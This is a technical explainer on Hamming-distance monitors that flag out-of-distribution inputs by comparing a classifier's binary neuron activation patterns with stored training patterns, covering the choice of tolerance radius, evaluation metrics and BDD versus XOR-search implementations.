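# Tolerance thresholds in Hamming-distance monitors for out-of-distribution inputs

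## Activation patterns, the exact check and its two kinds of error

A Hamming-distance monitor is a program that runs beside a trained neural network and warns when an input switches the network's neurons on and off in a combination far from every combination that the training data produced. Such monitors exist because a classifier always returns an answer, even for an input unlike anything in its training data. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained only on handwritten digits. The network classified around 4,000 of them as digits with a probability between 0.95 and 1. The network's own confidence therefore does not reliably reveal unfamiliar inputs, and the correct answer is not available at run time for comparison. A monitor has to rely on indirect signs, such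 as an unfamiliar state inside the network.

Deciding what counts as unfamiliar is difficult because a monitor that requires an exact match with a recorded combination warns about many ordinary inputs, while one that tolerates differences misses some strange ones. The radius, γ, is the maximum number of neurons that can differ without triggering a warning.

### From a layer's values to a string of bits

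Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list, with one number per neuron. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. In many networks that function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero.

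Suppose a layer has five neurons whose sums for some image are 1.9, 0.4, −0.8, −2.1 and −0.3. ReLU turns these into 1.9, 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. The image's activation pattern at that layer has a 1 for each neuron whose value is above zero and a 0 for each of the others, so here it is 11000. Zero is the natural cut-off for ReLU, but others work too. Cheng's follow-up paper, *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020), also allows the neuron's average value in training.

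The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions in which they differ, so 11000 and 11010 are at distance 1. The inputs for which a neuron's sum is zero form a flat boundary between those that turn the neuron on and those that leave it off. For a network with one hidden layer, *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the distance as the number of these boundaries that a straight line from one input to the other crosses. In a deeper layer, the same holds for a straight line between the previous layer's outputs for the two inputs. Each boundary crossed adds one to the distance, however far beyond it the input lies. For example, an image with values 190, 40, 0, 0 and 0 would also have the pattern 11000.

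Discarding the sizes reduces classification accuracy very little in large networks. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Sign Code*, trained 540 image classifiers and replaced each one's final decision with a vote among the training images nearest in Hamming distance at the last hidden layer. The vote was about as accurate as the network itself in large networks, but clearly worse in shallow or narrow ones. The result also held for SiLU, GELU and tanh, smooth functions that have replaced ReLU in most modern networks and that preserve the sign of the sum. This is decent evidence that patterns of the same class lie close together, but the study used ordinary test images, so it doesn't show where the patterns of novel inputs fall.

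### The monitor of 2018

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) introduced the method in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, which they presented in 2019 at DATE, a European conference on electronic design. Two of them were researchers at the Bavarian institute fortiss and one was at the car-parts maker DENSO. They had automated driving in mind, and their opening example is a scooter that a network labels as a car.

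Building the monitor starts after training has finished and changes nothing in the network. The builder picks a layer close to the output, where neurons tend to respond to high-level features, and runs the whole training set through the network once more. Whenever the network classifies an image correctly, the builder adds the image's pattern to a set kept for that class. In symbols, the stored patterns for class c are

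$$Z_c = \{\,\mathrm{pat}(x) : x \text{ is a training image of class } c \text{ and the network answers } c\,\}.$$

At run time, the network classifies a new image, say as a car, and the monitor looks for the image's pattern among the stored patterns for cars. The exact check accepts the image only if its pattern is there. The monitor uses the predicted class because the true class is unknown. Checking against the predicted class can also catch misclassifications. If the network mistakes a truck for a car, the truck's pattern may be common for trucks and still trigger a warning, because no correctly classified car produced it.

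Leaving out the misclassified training images seems to help, at least in a related monitor that stores ranges of neuron values instead of bits. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) found that this monitor detected 77% of the network's errors on average without those images and 75% with them, at almost the same precision. The gain is small but consistent across their 54 test scenarios.

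Cheng and colleagues saw from the start that exact matching would be too strict, and they built the tolerance into the definition. Call the smallest Hamming distance from a pattern p to any stored pattern of the predicted class its nearest distance. The monitor with radius γ accepts p when

$$\min_{q \in Z_c} H(p,q) \le \gamma .$$

The exact check is the case γ = 0. The accepted set, which the 2018 paper calls the comfort zone, contains every pattern that passes and grows quickly with γ. For fast lookup, the paper stores this set in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph in which a query reads each bit at most once.

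Suppose the stored patterns for "car" are 11000, 11010 and 01010, and the network labels two new images as cars. Image A has the pattern 11100 and image B has 00111.

| Image | Distance to 11000 | Distance to 11010 | Distance to 01010 | Nearest distance | γ = 0 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (11100) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | warning | accepted |
| B (00111) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | warning | warning |

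If A is a car at dusk and B is a scooter, radius 1 is a clear improvement, since it removes a needless warning and keeps the useful one. But if A were the scooter and B the car, the distances would be exactly the same, and radius 1 would accept the scooter and still reject the car. We can't tell from the patterns alone which case holds, so finding out whether a given radius helps requires experiments.

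### Why the exact check warns so often

A layer of 40 neurons has 2⁴⁰ possible patterns, about a trillion. MNIST, the usual collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. Most of the possible patterns never occur for any real digit, but ordinary digits still produce far more than a training set can contain.

He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, measured how often images share a pattern. If n images produce m distinct patterns, their redundancy ratio is (n − m)/n, which is 0 when every image has a different pattern. In very narrow networks trained on MNIST, the ratio was nearly 1. As the layers got wider, it fell to almost 0 on both training and test images. An exact check on the full pattern of a wide network would therefore reject nearly every new input.

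The Good–Turing estimate approximates the chance that the next draw is of a kind not yet in the sample by the share of draws whose kind occurred exactly once. So if 30% of the stored car images have a pattern that no other stored car image shares, the exact check should warn about roughly 30% of new, ordinary, correctly classified cars. The estimate assumes that new images behave like the training images. Training fitted the network's weights to those images, so the true rate may well be higher.

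Monitoring a single late layer reduces the problem. He and colleagues also examined networks with five hidden layers of 40 neurons each, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The redundancy ratio was almost always 0 in the first layer and rose towards the last, so more images shared patterns in later layers. But monitoring a late layer does not remove the problem. In the 2018 traffic-sign experiment, the exact check flagged about 33% of validation images, while the network misclassified only about 3%.

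### False alarms, missed novelty and AUROC

A novel, or out-of-distribution (OOD), input comes from outside the distribution that the network learned from. When a monitor is meant to detect novel inputs, a warning on an ordinary input is a false alarm, and the acceptance of a novel input is a missed novelty. The detection rate is the share of novel inputs that trigger a warning. Raising γ can only add patterns to the accepted set, so neither the false-alarm rate nor the detection rate can rise.

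Measuring false alarms requires held-out data, meaning ordinary inputs that were not used to train the network or build the monitor. The images that produced the stored patterns can't be used, because their distance to the nearest stored pattern is 0 and they pass at every radius. Cheng and colleagues present it as a strength of the method that any pattern the monitor reports as unseen really is unseen. This is true by construction, but it doesn't rule out false alarms, because an ordinary input such as a car at dusk can also produce an unseen pattern.

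Even the exact check can miss novel inputs, because very different values can give the same bits. He et al. fed random points to networks trained on MNIST and found redundancy ratios above 0.8, or fewer than one distinct pattern for every five points. If the monitor has stored one of those patterns, a large batch of random points passes at radius 0.

Postponing the choice of radius is often convenient. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up, in which a detector gives each input a score and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. For a Hamming monitor, the score is the nearest distance and the threshold is the radius γ. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) evaluates the score without requiring a choice of γ. It is the probability that a random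 novel input scores higher than a random ordinary one, with ties counting half.

Suppose four ordinary inputs have nearest distances 0, 0, 1 and 2, and two novel inputs have 1 and 3, which makes eight pairs. The novel distance of 3 is larger than all four ordinary distances. The novel distance of 1 is larger than two, equal to one and smaller than one. Counting the tie as half gives 6.5 out of 8, an AUROC of about 0.81. With γ = 0, the false-alarm rate is 50% and the detection rate is 100%. With γ = 1 they are 25% and 50%, and with γ = 2 they are 0% and 50%. The AUROC is the same for all of these monitors, so it can't be used to choose the radius γ. Ties also matter more here than for most detectors, because nearest distances are small whole numbers.

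### Novel inputs and wrong answers

Researchers have used activation patterns to look for two different things, network errors and novel inputs. Cheng and colleagues looked for errors, counting how many of the flagged images the network had misclassified. In *Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples Using Binary Neuron Activation Patterns*, Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2023) use the same kind of bits to look for novel inputs. Guérin and colleagues argue that these are separate problems and that the real purpose of a runtime monitor is to detect errors.

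A novel input can be harmless. When the brightness of CIFAR-10 photographs went up by a factor of 2, the accuracy of one network in Guérin and colleagues' paper fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. Anyone who counts the bright photographs as novel has to accept that a perfect novelty detector would discard four right answers for every wrong one. (For images of a class the network has never had, this cannot happen, because every answer is wrong.)

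A network can also misclassify inputs that are not novel. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector and measured what share of the network's errors it caught. In 18 experiments with images of new classes, the median share was below 93%. The errors it missed were on images from the known classes.

Even that figure probably overstates the value of novelty detection, since it depends on how many novel images the test contains. If the network gets 6.3% of 10,000 ordinary images wrong, it makes 630 errors. Adding 10,000 images of new classes raises the total to 10,630 errors, of which a perfect novelty detector catches 10,000, or 94%. With only 100 images of new classes, which is closer to what most deployed systems would meet, it catches 100 errors out of 730, or 14%.

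Guérin and colleagues have the better argument when the harm comes from wrong answers. But detecting novelty is also useful. Cheng and colleagues suggest that developers can treat frequent unseen patterns as a sign that road conditions have drifted from the training data, which is worth knowing before the network starts making errors. Either target is defensible, but results measured against one do not apply to the other. If a network trained only on sunny roads correctly classifies a car in a snowstorm, flagging that input is a success for a novelty detector but a false alarm for an error detector.

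### Which inputs count as positive

Many benchmarks report the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR@95) alongside AUROC. FPR@95 is often not a false-alarm rate, despite its name.

*OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark suite for novelty detection, treats ordinary inputs as the positive class, so the true positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector accepts. Fixing this rate at 95% fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the "false positives" are novel inputs that the detector accepts. *In or Out?* (2023) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) also define FPR@95 as the fraction of novel inputs that the detector falsely accepts. Under this definition, an FPR@95 of 30% means that the detector misses 30% of novel inputs.

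*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, uses the opposite convention. Anomalies are positive, the threshold is set to catch 95% of them, and FPR@95 is the share of clean inputs above that threshold, so an FPR@95 of 30% is a false-alarm rate. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, mixes the two conventions. It treats novel inputs as positive but measures the false positive rate at the point where 95% of the ordinary data is correctly classified. The choice of convention doesn't affect AUROC, which stays the same when the classes are swapped and the score is reversed.

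This figure is also difficult to use with Hamming monitors because the radius increases in whole steps, and often no radius accepts exactly 95% of ordinary inputs. With the four ordinary inputs above, radius 1 accepts 75% and radius 2 accepts all of them, so any value given at "95%" is either the value for radius 2 or an interpolation that no single radius achieves.

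## What each step of the radius adds to the accepted set

In 2018, Cheng and colleagues defined the accepted set by growing it one bit at a time. At radius 0 it contains only the stored patterns of class c. At radius γ it contains everything it held at γ − 1, plus every pattern that differs in exactly one bit from something already in it. With n monitored neurons,

$$Z_c^{0} = Z_c, \qquad Z_c^{\gamma} = Z_c^{\gamma-1} \cup \{\,p \in \{0,1\}^n : H(p,p') = 1 \text{ for some } p' \in Z_c^{\gamma-1}\,\}.$$

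With three neurons and the single stored pattern 001, raising the radius to 1 adds 101, 011 and 000 to the accepted set. Raising it to 2 adds 111, 100 and 010, and raising it to 3 adds 110, so the monitor then accepts all eight patterns.

### Growing the set and limiting the distance

This construction gives the same set as the rule "accept if the nearest distance is at most γ". If a pattern p differs from some stored pattern q in d bits, with d at most γ, then changing those bits one at a time turns q into p. Each change is one growth step, so p enters the set by step d, and patterns never leave the set. Conversely, any p in the set for radius γ was reached from a stored pattern by at most γ single-bit changes, so its distance from that pattern is at most γ, and smaller if some changes cancel out. Räty (2018), in *Uniqueness in Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem*, uses the same identity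 for arbitrary sets of bit strings: the t-step neighbourhood of a set is the one-step neighbourhood of its (t − 1)-step neighbourhood.

The accepted set grows through the intermediate patterns on the way from q to p, whether or not the network can produce them.

The monitor is therefore a nearest-neighbour detector whose threshold is γ. Olber and colleagues build theirs this way too, but compare each input with the patterns of all training images, whereas Cheng and colleagues use only those of the predicted class. At the same layer and radius, pooling the classes can only enlarge the accepted set. For example, a truck the network labels as a car passes a pooled monitor if its pattern is common for trucks.

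*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) applies the same idea to the neurons' actual values. Its score is the straight-line distance from the input's feature vector to the k-th nearest training vector.

### How many patterns one stored pattern admits

A pattern at distance exactly k from a stored pattern differs from it in k of the n positions, and there are C(n,k) ways to choose those positions. Adding up the distances from 0 to γ gives the number of patterns that one stored pattern admits:

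$$V(n,\gamma) = \binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \dots + \binom{n}{\gamma}.$$

Mathematicians call this group of patterns a Hamming ball. The table gives its size for three pattern lengths. Cheng and colleagues monitored 21 neurons in their traffic-sign network (a quarter of a layer of 84) and 40 in their digit network. Olber and colleagues reduce a convolutional layer with 512 channels to one bit per channel, which gives a 512-bit pattern.

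| Monitored bits | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 | 22 | 232 | 1,562 |
| 40 | 1 | 41 | 821 | 10,701 |
| 512 | 1 | 513 | 131,329 | about 22.4 million |

Each increase in the radius adds more patterns than the one before, until the radius reaches about half the pattern length. For patterns of n neurons, the k-th step adds (n − k + 1)/k times as many patterns as the previous step. With 40 neurons, the first step adds 40 patterns, the second 780 and the third 9,880. Going from radius 2 to radius 3 therefore adds almost 250 times as many patterns as going from 0 to 1.

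### From one stored pattern to the whole set

With M stored patterns, the accepted set contains at most M × V(n,γ) patterns. Dividing this bound by 2ⁿ gives an upper limit on the share of all possible patterns that the monitor accepts.

Suppose the monitor for stop signs has 600 stored patterns of 21 bits. At radius 3 it accepts at most 600 × 1,562 = 937,200 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns, or 45%. Suppose the monitor for one digit has 6,000 stored patterns of 40 bits, about one for each MNIST training image of that digit. At the same radius it accepts at most 64 million of about 1.1 trillion possible patterns, or 0.006%. The digit monitor has ten times as many stored patterns, and the ball around each is almost seven times as large, but its share is several thousand times smaller because the 19 extra bits multiply the number of possible patterns by more than 500,000. With 512 bits, 60,000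 stored patterns at radius 3 cover at most about one pattern in 10¹⁴², a share too small to be informative.

These are upper limits because the calculation counts a pattern twice if it lies near two stored patterns. Two balls overlap unless their centres differ in more than 2γ bits. Stored patterns of the same class tend to be much closer together than that, since they come from similar images.

Räty's paper can be used to calculate how much overlap between balls can reduce the accepted set. For two stored patterns, the overlap is largest when they differ in one or two bits, and the second then adds C(n − 1, γ) patterns to the ball of the first. With 21 bits and radius 3, that is 1,140 new patterns, nearly three quarters of the 1,562 in a full ball. With more stored patterns, the balls overlap more heavily. Harper's theorem, which Räty's paper studies, shows that the neighbourhood is smallest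 when the patterns are packed around one centre, filling each distance before starting the next. Applying the theorem to the 600 stop-sign patterns gives the lower limits below.

| Radius | Smallest possible share accepted | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 0.18% | 0.63% |
| 2 | 0.80% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 45% |
| 4 | 7.3% | none (the bound exceeds 100%) |

The true share of patterns accepted depends on how tightly the stored patterns cluster. At radius 3 it can range from 2.7% to 45%, so the number of stored patterns and the radius alone don't even determine the size of the accepted set. With only 21 bits, a computer can find the share by testing all two million patterns. For 40 bits, checking a random sample is the practical option, although the accepted share may be so small that a million random patterns contain only a few dozen accepted ones.

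### The radius at which everything passes

The monitor accepts every pattern, and so never warns, once γ reaches the covering radius of the stored set. *On the covering radius of small codes versus dual distance* (2017) defines this coding theory term as the smallest r at which every bit string lies within distance r of the set.

Counting gives a first estimate of the radius at which the balls cover every possible pattern. They can do so only if M × V(n,γ) is at least 2ⁿ, which the *Handbook of Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) lists as the sphere covering bound. This rules out full coverage below radius 4 for the 600 patterns of 21 bits, and below radius 9 for the 6,000 patterns of 40 bits.

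When the stored patterns are clustered, the monitor accepts every pattern only at a much larger γ. If a pattern is at distance d from a stored pattern, its complement, which has every bit flipped, is at distance n − d. The last patterns to be accepted are therefore the complements of those whose maximum distance to the stored patterns is smallest. If R is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all stored patterns, the monitor accepts everything exactly when γ reaches n − R. *Characterization of metrics induced by hierarchical posets* (2015) uses this relation for binary codes.

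For example, the three stored car patterns 11000, 11010 and 01010 all lie within one bit of 11010, so R = 1 and full coverage should come at radius 5 − 1 = 4. Counting confirms this. The monitor accepts 3 of the 32 possible patterns at radius 0, 13 at radius 1, 25 at radius 2, 31 at radius 3 and all 32 at radius 4. The last pattern it accepts is 00101, the complement of 11010.

The *Handbook of Error-Correcting Codes* notes that finding the covering radius is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. A lower limit is easy to get from the distance between any chosen pattern, such as the one that takes the majority value at each neuron, and the stored pattern farthest from it. If that distance is 12 in a layer of 40 neurons, the covering radius is at least 28, so the monitor rejects at least one pattern at every radius below 28.

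Values of γ in that range may still be unsafe, because a monitor becomes useless once it accepts every pattern the network produces in operation, even if it would still reject trillions of patterns that never occur. Cheng and colleagues warn of accepted sets this coarse.

### Why the accepted share is not the miss rate

The 0.006% can be read as a miss rate only if novel inputs produce uniformly random patterns. In that case, the digit monitor at radius 3 would miss at most one in 17,000 of them. This estimate might appeal to a developer with no examples of novel inputs, since calculating it requires only the stored patterns.

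Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, face the same difficulty with detectors that learn from examples of a single class. One of their examples is machine monitoring, where normal measurements are easy to collect but a fault might destroy the machine. A detector chosen only to minimise the rejection of normal examples would accept everything, so they also minimise the volume that the detector accepts. They estimate this volume by scattering artificial outliers around the data and counting how many the detector accepts. They note that the volume gives the acceptance rate for outliers only if outliers are spread uniformly. They generate the artificial outliers in a region that fits closely around the data because, in many dimensions, points spread over a larger region almost never land near the data.

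Uniformly random bit strings are easy to reject at radius 3, because a random 40-bit string differs from any given stored pattern in 20 bits on average. The inputs that matter are those that share features with the training data, such as a scooter that looks like a small car from behind.

There is also direct evidence that networks don't produce patterns uniformly. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) trained networks on MNIST and counted the patterns over all neurons that occur on two-dimensional planes in input space, each passing through the origin and two training images. The count started at about half the square of the number of neurons and changed little during training. For a network with 60 neurons, that is about 1,800 patterns out of 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) conceivable ones. The result held even when they trained networks to memorise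 random data, a task for which having many patterns should help.

However, a slice is a small part of the input space, and an MNIST image has 784 pixels. For networks with fewer neurons than input dimensions, Hanin and Rolnick's theorem allows up to 2^n patterns, where n is the number of neurons, which is no restriction. We can't use their result to determine how many patterns a monitored layer can reach, but it does make a uniform spread look very implausible. So do the redundancy ratios above 0.8 that He and colleagues found for random points, because random 40-bit strings would repeat that often only with trillions of points.

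Novel inputs can also differ systematically from ordinary ones. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior*, examined the channels of a convolutional network. Each channel contains many neurons that respond to the same feature in different parts of the image. Ordinary inputs were much more likely than novel ones to activate a few neurons in a channel very strongly. A Hamming monitor might be able to use this difference if its cut-off is high enough that weak responses count as 0. With a cut-off at zero, weak and strong responses both count as 1.

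The accepted share is still useful for spotting a bad configuration. If a monitor accepts 45% of all patterns, it has little room to reject anything. A tiny share is much weaker evidence of a good configuration, because ordinary and novel inputs may both fall into the same small part of the pattern space.

### Nested sets and whole-number steps

Each accepted set contains the one before it:

$$Z_c^{0} \subseteq Z_c^{1} \subseteq Z_c^{2} \subseteq \dots$$

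Every input that triggers a warning at radius 2 also triggers one at radius 0 and radius 1, so neither the false-alarm rate nor the detection rate can rise as γ increases.

Raising the radius from γ − 1 to γ removes warnings only on inputs whose nearest distance is exactly γ. The false-alarm rate drops by the share of ordinary inputs at that distance, and the detection rate drops by the share of novel inputs there. Suppose 15% of ordinary inputs and 2% of novel ones lie at distance 1, while 3% of ordinary inputs and 10% of novel ones lie at distance 2. Raising the radius from 0 to 1 lowers the false-alarm rate by 15 percentage points and the detection rate by 2, which is a good trade in most settings. Raising it from 1 to 2 lowers the false-alarm rate by 3 points and the detection rate by 10.

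The number of patterns a step adds is a poor guide to how much it reduces the share of flagged images. In the 2018 traffic-sign experiment, the first step added only 21 patterns around each stored one but reduced that share from 33% to 15%. The third step added 1,330 around each stored pattern and reduced it by 2.5 points. Most of the patterns added at radius 3 never occurred in the validation images.

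Nesting also applies when the monitor is used to detect errors instead of novelty, so the share of misclassified images it flags can't rise with γ. But the share of *warnings* that are justified can rise or fall, depending on whether justified or unjustified warnings disappear faster.

The radius can take at most n + 1 values, and most of them are far too loose to use. A developer could not set the traffic-sign monitor to flag 25% of images, because that would require a radius between 0 and 1, and the radius must be a whole number. Real-valued distances allow finer thresholds. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* uses such distances and sets its threshold so that a chosen share of ordinary data passes, typically 95%, a target it can meet almost exactly.

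A Hamming monitor could achieve any warning rate between those of two neighbouring settings of γ by warning at random on a chosen fraction of the inputs at distance exactly γ. However, the same image might then trigger a warning on one occasion and pass on another, which is hard to defend in a safety system. Longer patterns should also allow finer control of the rate, since they usually spread the nearest distances over more values, so that each step affects fewer inputs.

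### The "sure guarantee"

Cheng and colleagues describe their monitor as giving a "sure guarantee" that any pattern it flags as unseen really is unseen. They expect this to make certification easier than the probabilistic claims of statistical detectors would. Conditions on real roads will probably differ from those in any test set, which makes probabilities estimated on it less reliable.

The monitor never rejects a stored pattern, because the set for radius 0 is part of the set for every larger radius. It issues a warning only when the input's pattern differs in more than γ bits from every stored pattern of the predicted class. Both facts follow from the definition of the accepted set, so they hold regardless of where the inputs come from.

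The 2018 monitor leaves out misclassified training images, so these can still trigger a warning. In the 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe a version that stores the patterns of the whole data set. This prevents those warnings, but it also means the monitor treats the patterns of known misclassified images as familiar.

The larger problem is that both statements concern warnings, while the danger lies in the inputs that the monitor accepts. A safety case needs a statement such as "if the input is novel, the monitor warns", which the definition does not imply. At radius 0, the monitor at least warns on every unseen pattern. From radius 1 on, it deliberately accepts some unseen patterns. With 21 bits and radius 3, it accepts up to 1,561 of them for each stored pattern. The guarantee about warnings is a weak argument for certifying a monitor because it holds for every γ, even at the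 covering radius, where the monitor never warns.

Yahiaoui and colleagues prove that if two activation patterns differ in one bit, the linear transformations that the network applies to the two inputs differ by a matrix of rank one. In a single monitored layer, switching a ReLU neuron on or off adds or removes one row of weights, so an input accepted at radius 3 goes through the same weights as some training image except in at most three rows. The input itself can still be very unlike every training image. The same paper cites earlier work in which inputs moved farther and farther from a starting point while the Hamming distance to it decreased.

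A stronger guarantee is possible if a proof covers everything the monitor accepts. The 2023 tutorial describes this for monitors that record the lowest and highest value of each neuron. A verification program checks that no combination of values within those ranges can lead to an unsafe output, and the monitor warns whenever a value leaves its range. An accepted input therefore cannot produce one of the unsafe outputs. This would be harder with a Hamming monitor, because a 1 only means that a value is above the cut-off, with no upper limit. The proof would have to cover arbitrarily large values for every accepted pattern, and each step of the radius would add more patterns to check.

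## How the tolerant check is built and run

With 512 monitored neurons and radius 3, a single stored pattern makes the monitor accept about 22.4 million patterns, so a monitor can't store them all as a plain list. Cheng and colleagues compress the whole accepted set into a binary decision diagram before deployment, and the running monitor looks up each new pattern in it. Olber and colleagues keep only the stored patterns and calculate the distance to the nearest one for every input. With the same stored patterns and radius γ, both programs issue the same warnings, but they differ in speed, memory use, and how easily a developer can change γ later.

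### Building the diagram

A binary decision diagram (BDD) works like a flow chart. Each node tests one bit of the pattern and has two exits, one for 0 and one for 1. Following the exits from the top leads to "accept" or "reject". The software deletes any node whose exits both lead to the same place, and merges nodes that start identical charts. As Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, each order of the bits gives exactly one reduced diagram.

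Adding all the stored patterns of a class to an empty diagram gives the accepted set for radius 0. To grow it, Cheng and colleagues use existential quantification, a standard operation in BDD software. Quantifying over bit j means "let this bit be anything". The result contains every pattern that was in the set already, and every pattern that would be in the set if bit j were flipped:

$$\exists_j Z = \{\,p : p \in Z \ \text{ or } \ p^{(j)} \in Z\,\},$$

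where p⁽ʲ⁾ is p with bit j flipped.

Their example starts from {001}. Quantifying over the first bit gives {-01}, where the dash stands for either value, so the set now holds 001 and 101. Doing the same to the second bit of the original set gives {0-1}, and to the third {00-}. The union of the three results is the accepted set for radius 1. One round of this adds one unit of radius:

$$Z_c^{\gamma} = \exists_1 Z_c^{\gamma-1} \cup \exists_2 Z_c^{\gamma-1} \cup \dots \cup \exists_n Z_c^{\gamma-1}.$$

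Every quantification in a round must start from the diagram for the previous radius. If the program instead freed the second bit in {-01}, it would get {--1}, which contains a pattern at distance 2, and freeing the third bit too would make it accept all eight patterns.

For 40 neurons and a radius of 2, the program performs 80 quantifications per class, or 800 for ten digits, without listing the patterns it adds.

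### What the diagram costs

A query reads each bit at most once, so with 40 neurons it takes at most 40 steps at any radius. Tolerance makes the diagram larger and slower to build.

The diagram for a single stored pattern stays small. It only has to track how many bits have differed so far, which takes (γ + 1)(n − γ) nodes for n neurons and radius γ. With 40 neurons and radius 3, 148 nodes represent all 10,701 patterns in the ball. A larger radius doesn't always require more nodes. The pattern 001 needs 3 nodes at radius 0, 4 at radius 1, 3 at radius 2 and none at radius 3, where the diagram accepts every input pattern without checking any bits.

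With thousands of stored patterns, the diagram has to track the differences from every stored pattern still within the tolerance, which means far fewer nodes can be merged. The diagram stays manageable at 21 neurons, because no set of 21-bit patterns needs more than about 197,000 nodes. At 40 neurons the corresponding limit is about 39 billion, too high to guarantee a manageable size. Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 variables, one per monitored neuron, but they report no diagram sizes or building times. For wider layers they suggest monitoring only the neurons that most influence the class.

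*BDD4BNN* (2021) reports measurements of diagrams over Hamming balls, but its diagrams serve a different purpose. They encode what a network with binary values computes on all inputs within r bits of a given image. With eight networks and ten images, all 80 cases succeeded up to r = 4, but only 75 did at r = 5 and 48 at r = 6. The others ran out of memory or time. Since a ball on its own needs so few nodes, most of the growth probably came from representing the network's computation, which a monitor doesn't have to do. A monitor's diagram may therefore become too large at a quite different radius.

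The order of the bits can affect the diagram's size more than the radius does. Suppose a set contains every 40-bit pattern in which neurons 1 and 21 agree, 2 and 22 agree, and so on up to 20 and 40. If the diagram reads the two neurons of each pair consecutively, it can check each pair before moving on, and it needs 60 nodes. If it reads neurons 1 to 20 first, it needs a separate branch for each of their roughly one million combinations before it can compare any pair, and it grows to about 3.1 million nodes.

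Real layers probably have weaker regularities than this, so reordering would help them less. Boniol and colleagues measured its effect on a lookup table from a collision-avoidance system for drones, using the same Python package, dd, as Cheng and colleagues. The table has about 90 million entries, each identified by 30 bits. The diagram had 902,180 nodes in the original order and 483,638 after automatic reordering. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues recommend reordering before deployment to save memory. They also note that finding the best order is NP-complete, so in practice the software relies on rules of thumb.

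### Searching the stored patterns

The alternative uses the XOR operation and needs no diagram. XOR writes a 1 wherever two bit strings differ, so 11100 XOR 11010 is 00110. The number of ones is the Hamming distance, here 2. Olber and colleagues do this for every stored pattern and keep the smallest count, which is the nearest distance.

Regardless of γ, storing 60,000 of their 512-bit patterns takes 3.84 MB (60,000 × 512 / 8 bytes) if the program packs eight bits into a byte. PyTorch, the library they used, stores each true-or-false value in a whole byte, so without packing the same patterns take 30.7 MB. Each further monitored layer needs its own array.

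A 512-bit pattern fills eight 64-bit machine words, so one search through 60,000 patterns takes 480,000 XOR operations and the same number of bit counts. This is far more work than following a path through a diagram, but the comparisons are independent, so a graphics processor (GPU) can perform many of them at once.

Olber and colleagues measured an average of 8 ms per image on VGG-16 and 15 ms on ResNet-50, two standard image classifiers. They used a computer with an Intel i7-3930K processor and a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, both now old.

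| Detector | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the network's confidence | 2 ms | 7 ms |
| Hamming distance search | 8 ms | 15 ms |
| ODIN (adjusts the input and rescales the confidence) | 10 ms | 28 ms |
| Mahalanobis (distance to each class's average activations) | 217 ms | 86 ms |

The times seem to include running the network, since the confidence threshold needs almost no further calculation. If so, extracting and comparing the patterns adds roughly 6 ms on VGG-16 and 8 ms on ResNet-50. The 2023 tutorial gives 10 images per second as a realistic rate for a car's perception system, or 100 ms per image. The search fits easily within that limit on this hardware, though a small processor without a GPU could be much slower.

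Olber and colleagues also write that efficiency problems make the 2018 monitor unscalable to any modern network, but they did not time it. Their objection holds for a diagram over all 512 channels, well beyond the limit of about 200 variables. It is too strong for a late layer of 40 or 84 neurons, where a query takes at most 84 steps.

### When a search tree helps

A search tree can avoid some of the comparisons and still give an exact answer. A ball tree, for example, sorts the stored patterns into nested groups and records each group's centre and the distance from it to the farthest member. If a new pattern is 200 bits from a group's centre and every member lies within 60 bits of that centre, no member can be closer than 140 bits to the new pattern. Once the search has found a stored pattern at distance 90, it can skip the whole group.

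In their paper, Olber and colleagues mention the ball tree as an option for very large training sets but use the plain XOR search. Their conference slides describe building a ball tree for each layer and class and searching only the patterns of the predicted class. With ten equally common classes, this leaves a tenth of the patterns to search. Restricting the search can also change the verdict, because searching all classes together can accept more inputs.

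Hashing is faster still because it checks only stored patterns that are likely to be close, but it may miss the nearest one. If the program calculates the actual distance to the patterns it finds, the result can be too large but never too small. An approximate search of this kind can therefore cause extra false alarms, but it never accepts an input that an exact search would reject.

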